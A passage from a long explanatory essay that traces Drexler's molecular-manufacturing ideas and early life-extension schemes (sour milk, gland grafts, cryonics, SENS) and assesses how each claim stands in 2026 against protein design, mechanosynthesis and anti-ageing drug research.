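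Drexler was right that chemists would design proteins before they could predict how natural ones fold. By 1988 they had designed a small protein called alpha-4 from scratch, while the prediction problem remained unsolved. In a short review that year, Drexler reported that alpha-4 had a folding stability of about 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size.

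Drexler then argued that designed proteins could form machines. He listed a molecular counterpart for each kind of mechanical part: collagen for cables, the rotary motors of swimming bacteria for motors, single chemical bonds for bearings, and genes for stored programs. A machine made of such parts could hold two molecules in position and make them react at a chosen spot, whereas chemists ordinarily mix molecules in a flask and wait for them to collide in the right orientation.

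Because protein machines would work only in water at moderate temperatures, Drexler wanted to use them to build a stiffer second generation of machines. He estimated that such technology could fit at least 10^15 computing elements into a cubic centimetre. He also thought it could repair tissue damaged by freezing, which would matter a great deal to supporters of cryonics.

### Assemblers and nanofactories

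Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986) for the general public. The book opens by contrasting coal with diamonds and cancer with healthy tissue, pairs that differ in how their atoms are arranged. Drexler called his second-generation machines "assemblers". In a definition that appears in the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, he wrote that they would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". In 1981 he had been more cautious, speculating only that such machines could make most structures of technological interest.

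A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10^23 atoms, so an assembler that placed a billion atoms every second would take 19 million years to build a twelve-gram object. Drexler proposed assemblers that could copy themselves. In his example, each machine makes one copy in a thousand seconds, so after ten hours and 36 doublings there are more than 68 billion machines. A machine that escaped would multiply just as fast if it found enough raw material, and Drexler warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth.

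*Nanosystems* (1992) was a technical book for scientists and engineers. It grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), in which he developed methods for designing and modelling mechanical systems with moving parts a few nanometres across. The book described a factory that would fit on a desk. Conveyors would carry molecules to tiny positioning devices, which would join them into small parts for larger devices to assemble. Drexler later stressed that the factory contained no roaming self-copying robots, though a factory of this kind could make another.

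The book relies heavily on calculations about whether heat would ruin the accuracy of such devices. An arm's stiffness, *k*, is the force needed per unit of distance to push its tip sideways. Heat makes the tip stray by a typical distance of √(*k*_B*T*/*k*), where *T* is the temperature and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the distance between bonded atoms. The chance that it is more than 0.1 nanometres off target is about six in a million. For an arm a tenth as stiff, the chance is about three in ten. The scheme can therefore tolerate room temperature only if the machines are made of very stiff material, which is one reason Drexler wanted to move beyond proteins.

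Drexler's claims about output depend on the small size of the parts. A part a millionth the size, moving at the same speed, finishes each movement in a millionth of the time. A kilogram of such machinery could therefore do a million times as much work as a kilogram of ordinary machinery.

### Exploratory engineering

Drexler called this kind of work exploratory engineering. It uses known physical laws to analyze devices that nobody can yet make. People often reason this way informally. In 1981 he pointed out that most people would accept, without asking to see a design, that a clock could be made of zirconium.

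Exploratory engineering can support the claim that a class of devices is possible and would meet some minimum level of performance. The designer can choose a device that is easy to analyse over the best one, and can leave wide margins for error. A clumsy mechanical computer, with rods in place of wires, may be a better subject than an electronic one because its behaviour is easier to calculate.

Like an existence proof, exploratory engineering doesn't show how to build a device or when it will be built. It also offers few chances to discover mistakes. An ordinary engineer who leaves out an important effect finds out when the prototype fails, but an exploratory engineer has no prototype and depends on critics to notice the omission.

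The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, published 54 years before the first satellite, and with the space elevator, a cable from the ground into orbit. Both proposals rest on sound physics, but only the rocket has been built, because the elevator would need a carbon material far stronger than anything manufacturers can produce at the required length. Materials and manufacturing are also the least proven parts of Drexler's scheme.

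### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He had become interested in nanotechnology after reading *Engines of Creation*, but in his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he argued that the assemblers described in the book could never exist.

Smalley's argument started from the fact that the strength of a bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so a machine that adds one atom has to control the neighbouring atoms too. He supposed that this would take a separate mechanical finger for each atom. But the reaction happens in a space about a nanometre across, and the fingers are made of atoms, so they would not all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and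 could often not be released in the right place. Smalley called both problems fundamental and said neither could be avoided.

Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter, which became the first of four in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already held by their bonds. Ribosomes and enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without a finger for each atom.

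Drexler's comparison of assemblers to enzymes is a good reply to the fat fingers argument, which would rule out enzymes if it were sound. But Smalley answered that if assemblers work like enzymes, they need water, and chemistry in water can't produce a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. If they don't use water, he wrote, Drexler had to explain what would replace it in folding molecules and steering reactions. Smalley said this would be a vast area of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

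Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, so the factories would not need a liquid, and keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemists already made diamond, metals and semiconductors without water, by reactions in gases, and mechanical positioning would also control where each reaction took place. He expected well-chosen molecules to allow millions of reactions a second, with errors as rare as those of a computer's switches.

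Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would usually cause some reaction, but rarely the intended one, because all the atoms involved have to move along a particular path. He thought a robot arm could reliably perform only "a very, very short list" of reactions. Performing more would require a tool that surrounded and guided the molecules, which would amount to an enzyme in a liquid.

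Smalley was wrong to call assemblers impossible on the grounds he first gave. His point about water was better, though he overstated it. Studying enzymes could not establish whether dry, stiff machines could do precise chemistry, and in 2003 neither Smalley nor Drexler had much experimental evidence on that question. "A very short list" is a claim about how many reactions work, so chemists could test it only by trying reactions one at a time.

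### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. Congress had meanwhile ordered a study of whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts drift together and join without guidance, could be used for manufacturing. The National Research Council appointed a committee, which decided to also consider more ambitious manufacturing systems, including Drexler's.

The paper concluded that self-assembly could produce materials and devices of moderate complexity. Simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a perfect product falls as the number of parts rises. If each part has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, about 37 per cent of objects with 1,000 parts will be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 objects with 10,000 parts.

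The committee found Drexler's proposals hard to judge. His arguments used accepted science, but researchers had not demonstrated many of his key ideas in the laboratory. It is possible to calculate that a structure would be stable without knowing how to build it, and the tools required did not exist. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would eventually achieve. It recommended funding experiments that linked the theory to demonstrable results.

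Drexler later called these recommendations favourable in a note to *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. That reading is generous, because the committee also said that the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. But it did not endorse Smalley's view that the machines were impossible. It also cited evidence against a strict reading of his point about water, noting that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in a watery environment.

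### How the claims stand in 2026

Protein design has gone much as Drexler hoped, though it took longer than the early success with alpha-4 might have suggested. It was slow, specialised work for decades, then became much faster in the 2020s, after AI systems learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins. RFdiffusion, a leading design program, began as a network for predicting structures. Drexler was right that design could succeed before prediction did, but progress on prediction then greatly helped design.

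In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one of two sets of laboratory tests, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins, and specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), RFdiffusion's developers had reported 19 per cent in their original paper, though the two figures come from different experiments.

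In the other set, the models redesigned parts of existing proteins. They changed the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions stuck to their targets. So did 179 of 272 redesigned pieces of five antibodies used as medicines. Drexler wrote in 1981 that even a low success rate would lead to a growing stock of working designs, and one success in nine tries is easily enough for that. But a machine part has to do more than stick to a target, and none of these proteins picks up a molecule and attaches it somewhere else.

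DNA has proved easier to build with than protein in some ways, because its strands pair up by simple rules. The chemist Nadrian Seeman proposed building lattices from it in 1982. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of Caltech folded a long strand of virus DNA into flat shapes about 100 nanometres across, including a smiling face. He did this by adding more than 200 short strands, each of which pinned two or more parts of the long strand together. In 2018 a group in Munich built a DNA platform with a 25-nanometre arm that electric fields could swing to a chosen position within milliseconds. The arm is a working positioning device, but it is floppy, works in water and carries loads without building anything from them.

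Chemists have made molecular motors, and three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular machines. As Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* points out, the prizewinners used ordinary chemical synthesis and did not place atoms one by one.

The best evidence on the dispute with Smalley comes from a company in Ottawa, CBN Nano Technologies. Researchers had moved single atoms with scanning tunnelling microscopes since about 1990, but the metal atoms in many of these experiments held together weakly and stayed put only at very low temperatures. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, formed strong chemical bonds by mechanical force. They used a flat-topped silicon chip covered with hydrogen, held above a surface scattered with upright "tool" molecules.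 Each tool has three legs, a rigid cage and a pair of carbon atoms at the tip, with an iodine atom as a cap. The procedure had four steps:

1. A pulse of voltage removes two hydrogen atoms from the chip and leaves two silicon atoms ready to bond.
2. A higher voltage strips the iodine from a tool and exposes its carbon pair.
3. The researchers line up the tool with the site, set the voltage to zero and bring the surfaces together in steps of a twentieth of a nanometre until a carbon atom bonds to the silicon.
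4. They pull the surfaces apart. The bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the carbon pair settles across the two silicon atoms.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team arranged nine carbon pairs in an X and added second pairs on top of the first, which produced four-carbon chains that nobody had reported before. They worked in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

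Step 4 raises the sticky fingers problem, because the tool has to let go of its carbon. Calculations could not settle whether it would, since they gave the two competing bonds almost the same strength. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, without the two prepared sites, the same tool gave up its carbon only 54 per cent of the time and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The team then replaced a germanium atom in the tool's cage with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom on all 163 attempts, including 100 at the less extreme temperature of 77 degrees above absolute zero. Smalley had identified a real difficulty, but chemists could deal with it by choosing the tool and preparing the site, without extra fingers or water.

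His prediction of a short list has held up better. So far these experiments add carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon pairs, and remove hydrogen or silicon atoms. The largest structures took about ten operations. At a 93 per cent success rate per step, 100 steps in a row would succeed only about once in a thousand tries, so much larger structures will need better yields or a way to correct mistakes. Blue and colleagues did correct one error by removing a stray silicon atom. Drexler expected computer-like reliability at millions of steps a second, which is far beyond what these experiments have achieved.

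The company has filed patents and wants to sell the technology. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, longtime supporters of Drexler's ideas who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, helped write both papers.

| Part of Drexler's programme | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proteins designed to fold as planned | Exists |
| Proteins designed to bind a chosen target | Exists, with many failures per success |
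| Self-assembled structures of a chosen shape | Exists, in DNA and protein |
| Molecular devices that move on command | Exists in simple forms |
| Strong bonds formed by mechanical positioning | Exists for a few reactions, in vacuum and extreme cold |
| Protein machines that build stiff, non-protein parts to order | Does not exist |
| Second-generation machines made of such parts | Does not exist |
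| Self-copying assemblers | Does not exist |
| Desktop nanofactories | Does not exist |

Protein and DNA designers can produce trillions of copies of a complicated object, but the objects are soft and mostly work in water. The Ottawa group can build stiff structures, but only a few atoms at a time, using a laboratory instrument instead of the molecular arm. In 1981 Drexler expected protein machines to combine these abilities, but nobody has yet made one that can. He said in 2022 that researchers were still "in the process of building tools that will enable us to build tools" for the job.

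## Early writing on greatly extending human life

People who wanted to lengthen life could immediately try their ideas on patients and on themselves, whereas Good could not build an ultraintelligent machine and Drexler could not build an assembler. A Nobel prizewinner lived on a sour-milk regimen for eighteen years, surgeons operated on hundreds of tired men, and in January 1967 a small group in California froze James Bedford, a retired professor of psychology. So by the time anyone proposed a modern programme against ageing, people associated life extension with a long list of failed treatments.

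### Metchnikoff's sour milk

Élie Metchnikoff, a Russian biologist who worked at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, shared the 1908 Nobel Prize for his research on immunity. He had studied phagocytes, the cells that swallow microbes and clear up debris in the body. He came to think that the same cells cause old age. Sengoopta (1993), in *Rejuvenation and the Prolongation of Life*, reconstructs the theory roughly as follows:

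1. Microbes in the large intestine rot its contents and produce poisons, which pass into the blood.
2. The poisons provoke the phagocytes into attacking the body's specialised cells, such as those of the brain and liver.
3. The phagocytes fill the gaps with connective tissue, which cannot do the work of the cells it replaces.
4. The organs gradually fail.

Metchnikoff considered the large intestine a leftover from evolution. He supposed that small plant-eating ancestors had needed somewhere to store their faeces, since stopping to defecate attracted predators. People no longer needed it, but evolution was too slow to remove it. He therefore thought old age was neither natural nor inevitable. He expected people who reached their full natural span to lose the wish to go on living.

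He proposed making the gut too acidic for the harmful microbes. He recommended drinking 300 to 500 cubic centimetres a day of boiled milk soured with pure cultures of lactic acid bacteria, and avoiding raw vegetables, which might bring in new microbes.

Parts of this were good science for 1900. Gut microbes do produce the chemicals he named, phagocytes do attack cells, and bacteriologists had recently traced one disease after another to microbes. But only one study supported his claim that the poisons came from the large intestine, and he tested the milk only on himself. He began in 1898, at 53, after his doctor found mild hardening of the arteries. He was often seriously ill in his last years and died at 71. He thought he would have done better if he had started younger. That is possible, but one man's life can't settle the question. In the early 1920s, bacteriologists at Yale found that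 the bacillus in his milk did not colonize the human gut.

Metchnikoff's theory has held up better than his treatment. Stambler traces today's probiotic diets back to him. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González (2025) note in *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* that a recent revision of the "hallmarks of ageing", a widely cited list of the processes behind bodily decline, added chronic inflammation and changes in gut microbes.

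### Operations on the sex glands

Eugen Steinach, a physiologist in Vienna, began with experiments on castrated animals. The young ones lost weight and fur and moved sluggishly, much as old animals do. They recovered when he put testicular tissue back. The sperm-producing part of the graft soon wasted away, but the cells between the sperm tubes survived, so he concluded correctly that these cells made the hormones.

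He then reasoned that old age was a kind of slow castration, and that he could reverse it by making the hormone-producing cells multiply. He expected that tying off the duct that carries sperm would build up pressure, so that the sperm-producing tissue would die back and the hormone-producing cells would grow into the space. He reported that within three to four weeks old rats gained weight and became active and sexually interested again.

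In 1918 he persuaded a surgeon, Robert Lichtenstern, to try this on people. The first patient was a worn-out coachman who was only 43. He gained weight, his skin became smoother, and he was still vigorous eighteen months later. Lichtenstern later did about four hundred of these operations, and surgeons elsewhere did many more. Sigmund Freud and the poet W. B. Yeats were among the patients. Nearly all the published results were good.

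Critics at the time asked whether the rats were old or just mangy, and many suspected, probably rightly, that the operation worked on people only by suggestion. Surgeons did not compare their patients with men given a sham operation, and they judged success by appetite, energy and mood, which respond strongly to expectation. Tens of millions of men have since had much the same duct cut for contraception, and it has not made them younger. The reasoning also had a gap, because the effects of castration may resemble those of old age without having the same cause.

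Serge Voronoff, a fashionable surgeon in Paris, preferred to add new tissue. He had seen eunuchs in Egypt and thought them prematurely old. He accepted Metchnikoff's account of phagocytes but believed that hormones protected the specialised cells from attack. He claimed to have rejuvenated old rams with tissue from young ones. In 1920 he grafted chimpanzee testicles into two men who had lost their own to tuberculosis. Both grafts failed, but he continued and was soon claiming that such grafts could make a man twenty to thirty years younger.

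Surgeons could already graft skin and bone from one part of a patient to another, so transplanting a gland from an ape did not seem absurd. Steinach objected that the body would reject the tissue, and would do so faster if it came from another species. He was right, but nobody understood why until the 1940s, when Peter Medawar and others showed that the immune system destroys foreign grafts.

Sengoopta thinks it unfair to dismiss all this as quackery, because much of the work followed the accepted science of its day. The methods were poor, however, and although a surgeon could see within weeks whether a patient felt better, finding out whether the patient would live longer took decades. That difficulty still slows the field.

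### Ettinger's argument for cryonics

Robert Ettinger's proposal got around the wait by moving it to after the patient's death. The argument of *The Prospect of Immortality* can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Death is gradual. When a doctor pronounces a patient dead, most of the body's cells are still intact, and a better-equipped doctor might not have given up.
2. Deep cold stops decay almost completely.
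3. Freezing a body soon after death preserves enough of the brain to keep the person's memory and character.
4. Medicine will eventually be able to repair the damage from freezing, cure whatever killed the patient, and reverse old age.
5. Somebody will keep the body cold until then, and will be willing to revive it.
6. Therefore a frozen person has some chance of living again. A buried or cremated person has none, so freezing is the better choice.

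Only Premise 4 rests wholly on future technology. Ettinger imagined large surgical machines operating on a frozen brain for decades or centuries, in places molecule by molecule, but he could not say how they would work. Drexler's 1981 paper later gave a rough idea of what such a machine might be.

The second premise is the safest. Liquid nitrogen boils at −196 °C, and a typical chemical reaction in the body (one with an activation energy of 50 kilojoules per mole) runs about 10^25 times more slowly at that temperature. Decay that takes one second in a warm body would take more than 10^17 years in liquid nitrogen.

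The harm comes from cooling a body to that temperature. As water freezes outside the cells, it draws water out of them and leaves a damaging concentration of salt. Ettinger could cite sperm that had survived freezing in glycerol, and hamsters that had recovered after ice formed in much of their bodies. But the hamsters were only about a degree below freezing, and for roughly an hour. Wood frogs likewise survive winters with more than half their body water frozen, but only at a few degrees below zero.

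Cryonics organisations now replace much of the water in tissue with antifreeze chemicals, so that the tissue hardens like glass and forms little ice. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota stored rat kidneys this way for up to a hundred days, rewarmed them and transplanted them into rats, which survived on them. This is progress on premise 3. But a rat's kidney weighs about a gram and a human brain about 1,400 grams, and large organs are much harder to cool and warm evenly without cracking. Nobody has revived a whole mammal from such low temperatures.

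The conclusion is weaker than it looks, even if all five premises are plausible. If premises 3, 4 and 5 are independent and each has an even chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is one in eight. Ettinger could fairly answer that this is better than nothing, but that answer would not justify the price of a century or more of storage if the chance were one in a million. Nobody has a good way of telling which figure is closer.

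### De Grey's repair programme

From 2002, Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist at Cambridge who had taught himself biology, argued that people alive today might live far longer without being frozen. He called his programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. Most biologists who hoped to treat ageing wanted to slow it, for example with drugs that imitate the effects of eating very little. De Grey wanted to let the damage ageing causes happen and repair it every so often.

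He had two reasons for preferring repair. One is that slowing ageing does little for people who are already old, since it leaves them with the damage they have. The other is that a repairer does not need to know how the body's chemistry causes the damage, which is extremely complicated. It is enough to know what the damage is and how to remove it. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, listed seven kinds:

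| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells that die and are not replaced | Stem cells, or signals that make other cells divide |
| Mutations that cause cancer | Delete the genes that let tumours divide without limit, then replace the body's stem cells every ten years or so |
| Mutations in mitochondria, the cell's power supply | Put spare copies of the affected genes in the cell nucleus |
| Worn-out cells that refuse to die | Kill them selectively |
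| Chemical links that stiffen tissue | Drugs that cut the links |
| Waste between cells, such as the amyloid found in Alzheimer's disease | Vaccines that prompt the immune system to clear it |
| Waste inside cells | Enzymes borrowed from microbes that can digest it |

These proposals vary greatly in difficulty. Killing worn-out cells requires a good drug. The cancer proposal would require doctors to alter genes throughout the body. Ordinary tissues would then also lose the ability to renew themselves, so patients would need regular deliveries of stem cells to stay alive.

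De Grey argued that the list of kinds of damage was probably complete, because biologists had not found a new category since the early 1980s. This is suggestive, but some kinds of damage might take longer than a present human lifetime to matter, and nobody would have seen those yet. A deeper objection is that damage may not be the main cause of ageing, in which case repairing it would help less than he expected.

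### Escape velocity

De Grey thought the first repairs would only have to keep patients alive until better ones arrived. Suppose treatments add *g* years to a person's remaining life each calendar year. The person also uses up one year, so remaining life changes by *g* − 1 years annually.

Life expectancy in the longest-lived country rose by three months a year for about 150 years, according to Bostrom (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*. A woman of 60 who can expect to live another 24 years would die at 84. If medicine added three months to her life expectancy each year, her remaining life would shrink by only nine months a year and last 32 years, so she would die at 92.

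If *g* is 1.2, her remaining life grows by about ten weeks a year, and at 90 she can expect 30 more years. She has passed *g* = 1, the threshold de Grey called "actuarial escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket leaving the Earth.

(The formula is a simplification. Even without new treatments, survivors' remaining life expectancy falls by less than a year annually, because those who have died drop out of the average. And the historical figure is for life expectancy at birth, so it flatters the progress medicine has made with older people.)

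De Grey also described the threshold in terms of the risk of death, which rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age in older adults. If medicine cut the risk at every age fast enough to cancel that rise, each person's risk would stay constant. At 60, the risk in a rich country is about 1 per cent a year. People whose risk stayed at that level would live another hundred years on average, and about one in 13,000 would reach 1,000. At 80, the risk is about 5 per cent a year. People whose risk stayed there would live another 20 years on average, and practically none would reach 1,000. De Grey could therefore write that the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to live to 150.

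The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on death rates continuing to fall quickly. In rich countries the risk of death at older ages has typically fallen by 1 or 2 per cent a year. De Grey's scenario required a fall of about 10 per cent every year, indefinitely. He argued that a 30 per cent gain in healthy life would give the first patients about 20 years to wait for the second round of treatments, which is a long time for scientific progress.

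Edge's *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* compared progress in life extension with aviation, where people took centuries to get off the ground and then went from the Wright brothers to Concorde in a lifetime. The example is awkward because Concorde last flew in 2003, and no airliner since has been as fast. Progress after a breakthrough can be quick for decades and then stop, which would be fatal to people relying on the next treatment.

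### The reply from biologists and the Technology Review challenge

In 2005 Huber Warner and 27 other researchers answered de Grey in *Science fact and the SENS agenda*, published in the journal *EMBO Reports*. They pointed out that none of his proposed therapies had been shown to lengthen the life of any organism. They called the idea that his programme could reverse ageing within our lifetimes "so far from plausible that it commands no respect at all" among informed scientists.

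De Grey replied in print that life extension reached beyond the study of ageing. The repairs he proposed came from fields such as stem cell research and microbiology, in which most of his critics were no more expert than he was. This was a fair point about the individual repairs, but it doesn't help much with the combination, since a stem cell specialist is not well placed to judge whether seven treatments together would rejuvenate a whole animal.

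The magazine *Technology Review* tried to settle the matter with a $20,000 prize, half of it funded by de Grey's own Methuselah Foundation. To win, a molecular biologist had to show that SENS was so wrong as to be "unworthy of learned debate" (quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Judge the SENS Challengers For Yourself*). Five teams entered and three qualified. In July 2006 a panel of five judges, including the geneticist Craig Venter, decided that nobody had won. According to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*, Venter wrote that the best entry, by Preston Estep and colleagues, had not shown that SENS was unworthy of discussion, but he also wrote that its proponents had "not made a compelling case for it".

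Neither side accepted this as a draw. *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006) complained that nobody on the panel knew the existing research on ageing, and repeated that SENS was not legitimate science or engineering. The magazine's editor, Jason Pontin, gave Estep's team the magazine's half of the money anyway. Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result* (2006) expressed annoyance at this. De Grey said the outcome made his critics' outspokenness look unwise.

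The challenge was a poor test of whether SENS would work. De Grey could win if SENS was merely worth debating, and an idea can be worth debating yet very unlikely to succeed. Warner's later criticism was more useful because he argued that success was too unlikely for the programme to be worth pursuing. In *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try*, de Grey (2006) praised Warner's measured tone but said that his conclusion rested on errors of fact and logic.

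By then de Grey had made a testable forecast. He defined "robust mouse rejuvenation" as tripling the remaining life of ordinary, long-lived mice with treatments that begin two-thirds of the way through their normal lifespan. He thought there was a high probability of achieving this within ten years if funders provided perhaps $100 million a year. He expected effective human therapies to take at least 25 years, and possibly 100.

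### How the claims stand in 2026

Nobody has come close to the mouse forecast, which requires mice that normally live three years to live to five after starting treatment at two. One of the best drug results so far comes from combining rapamycin, an immune suppressant given to transplant patients, with the cancer drug trametinib. The pair lengthened average life by 29 per cent in female mice and 27 per cent in males, as Nicoletti, Mangano and colleagues (2025) report in *From Elixirs to Geroscience*. That would add about ten months to a three-year lifespan, while the forecast requires 24. De Grey's forecast depended on money that his own organisations never had, so its failure is only mild evidence against him.

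Two of his seven repairs have made progress. Researchers engineered mice so that they could destroy the animals' worn-out cells, and doing so made the mice less frail and kept their organs working better. Doctors can also give Alzheimer's patients antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain. The antibodies slow the decline modestly but don't reverse it, which is disappointing for a theory in which removing the damage should restore function. A defender could reply that patients with symptoms have already lost many brain cells, and those need a different repair.

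Ordinary drugs have done better than his critics or supporters might have guessed. A programme funded by the US National Institute on Aging tests candidate drugs on genetically varied mice at three separate laboratories, so that a lucky result at one counts for little. Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026) report in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* that fourteen drugs or combinations have lengthened life in at least one sex. (Austad and Miller were among the 28 researchers who rejected SENS in 2005.) Rapamycin alone added 23 per cent to median life in males and 26 per cent in females. Most of the effective drugs worked even when mice began taking them in late middle age.

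About four-fifths of these mice die of cancer, so a drug might lengthen their lives by preventing tumours without affecting ageing. To check, researchers examined mice at 22 months, when most were still alive. Nine out of ten age-related tissue changes were less pronounced in mice on rapamycin, and five of the differences were statistically significant, including those in the heart, liver and tendons. This is fairly good evidence that rapamycin affects ageing in general. However, nine of the fourteen treatments worked only in males, and nobody knows why.

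No drug is known to slow ageing in people. In one 48-week study, healthy older adults on low, intermittent doses of rapamycin gained some lean muscle and reported feeling better, but these results don't show whether the drug extends life. Scientists have tried for nearly a decade, without success, to raise about $50 million to test metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, against several diseases of old age at once.

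It is also unclear how much a treatment that extends life in mice would extend it in people. A gain of a quarter would be about seven months for a mouse and about 20 years for a person. De Grey argued in 2004 that drugs imitating a restricted diet would give people something nearer to seven months. He reasoned that famines last as long for mice as for people, so a long-lived animal would gain little evolutionary advantage from delaying aging by the same proportion of its life as a mouse does. Results from monkeys are consistent with his argument but don't establish it. Monkeys on a restricted diet lived longer in one long study but not in another, perhaps because the comparison animals in the second study were already lean.

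The most ambitious human trial uses partial reprogramming. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found that switching on four genes could turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. Fully reprogramming cells inside the body would be disastrous, since they would lose their specialised functions and could form tumours. Partial reprogramming uses a shorter or weaker dose, in the hope of making a cell younger without changing its type. In *Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes in Aged Mice* (2024), Macip and colleagues gave three of the genes to very old mice. The treated mice lived a median of about eighteen more weeks, compared with nine for untreated ones, which more than doubled their remaining life but added only about two months.

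Life Biosciences, a Boston company co-founded by the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, is testing the same three genes in people with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The first patient, a man in his early seventies, had an injection in his left eye in April 2026, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). A harmless virus carries the genes into the eye, and they switch on only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can turn the treatment off. The eye is a relatively safe place to start because a mistake there is less likely to kill.

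In October the company reported that two of its first three patients had early signs of better vision and none had serious side effects (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). The safety board has since allowed three times the dose for the next group, according to 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026).

This is encouraging about safety, which the trial is meant to test, but it is very little evidence yet on whether the treatment works. Three people are too few, and scores on visual field tests vary from day to day and often improve with practice. The doctors also took the measurements on day 56, just as the planned eight weeks of doxycycline ended, so it is not clear that any benefit will last, as DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) points out. Even a lasting benefit would not show whether the cells had become younger or had merely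 healed. The company's chief scientist told Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, that it was not attempting "whole-body rejuvenation at this point in time".

Some biologists think that the whole push towards treatments has come too soon. Gems, Okholm and Lemoine (2024), in *Inflated expectations*, argue that investors are still acting on hopes from the 1990s that later research has undermined. Biologists had by then greatly lengthened the lives of worms by changing single genes, and it seemed that much the same machinery might control ageing in people. Since then:

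- The worms' large gains have turned out to depend partly on a self-destructive way of reproducing, rather like a spawning salmon's, which people do not share.
- Damage from reactive forms of oxygen, once a leading explanation of ageing, has proved not to be a major cause.
- Mice with defects in growth hormone live much longer than normal, but people with similar defects do not.
- The record for the longest human life stopped rising at about the turn of the century. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still holds it.

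Gems and colleagues write that many researchers gave up on explaining ageing and tested treatments anyway. They find it odd to be pessimistic about understanding ageing but optimistic about curing it. They compare the field with fast DNA sequencing, where two chemists worked out the principle in a Cambridge pub in 1997 and ten years of engineering followed. They found no equivalent insight behind the present enthusiasm for treating ageing, and they cite the $720 million that GlaxoSmithKline lost on resveratrol, a compound found in red wine.

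They are less convincing about the need for a theory. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers in the mouse programme found rapamycin's effect without an agreed explanation of ageing. Trial and error is slow, since more than four-fifths of the drugs experts propose for the programme fail, but it has produced results that held up at three laboratories.

The growth hormone result is much harder to answer. Austad and colleagues describe the first of these mutations, which lengthened the lives of mice by more than 40 per cent, as the first compelling evidence that a single gene could slow ageing in a mammal. If an effect that large disappears in people, rapamycin's smaller one may too. (People who cannot respond to growth hormone do seem to get unusually little cancer, so the effect may not disappear entirely.)

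A trial of rapamycin in pet dogs should give a better idea of how the drug would affect people than more work on mice. Dogs live several times as long as mice, share their owners' homes and get many of the same diseases. The trial is large enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 9 per cent change in lifespan, or about thirteen months for a dog that would otherwise live to twelve.

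## The view that the ideas had to wait for tools and evidence

A biologist who read Ettinger in 1964, or an engineer who heard Feynman in 1959, could have found the argument sound and still had no experiment to run. Scientists have limited time and money, and working on an idea that nobody can test leaves less of both for work that might produce a result. On this view, scientists could reasonably set the ideas aside without any prejudice against them or their authors, and expect to return once somebody had built the missing instrument or found the missing evidence.

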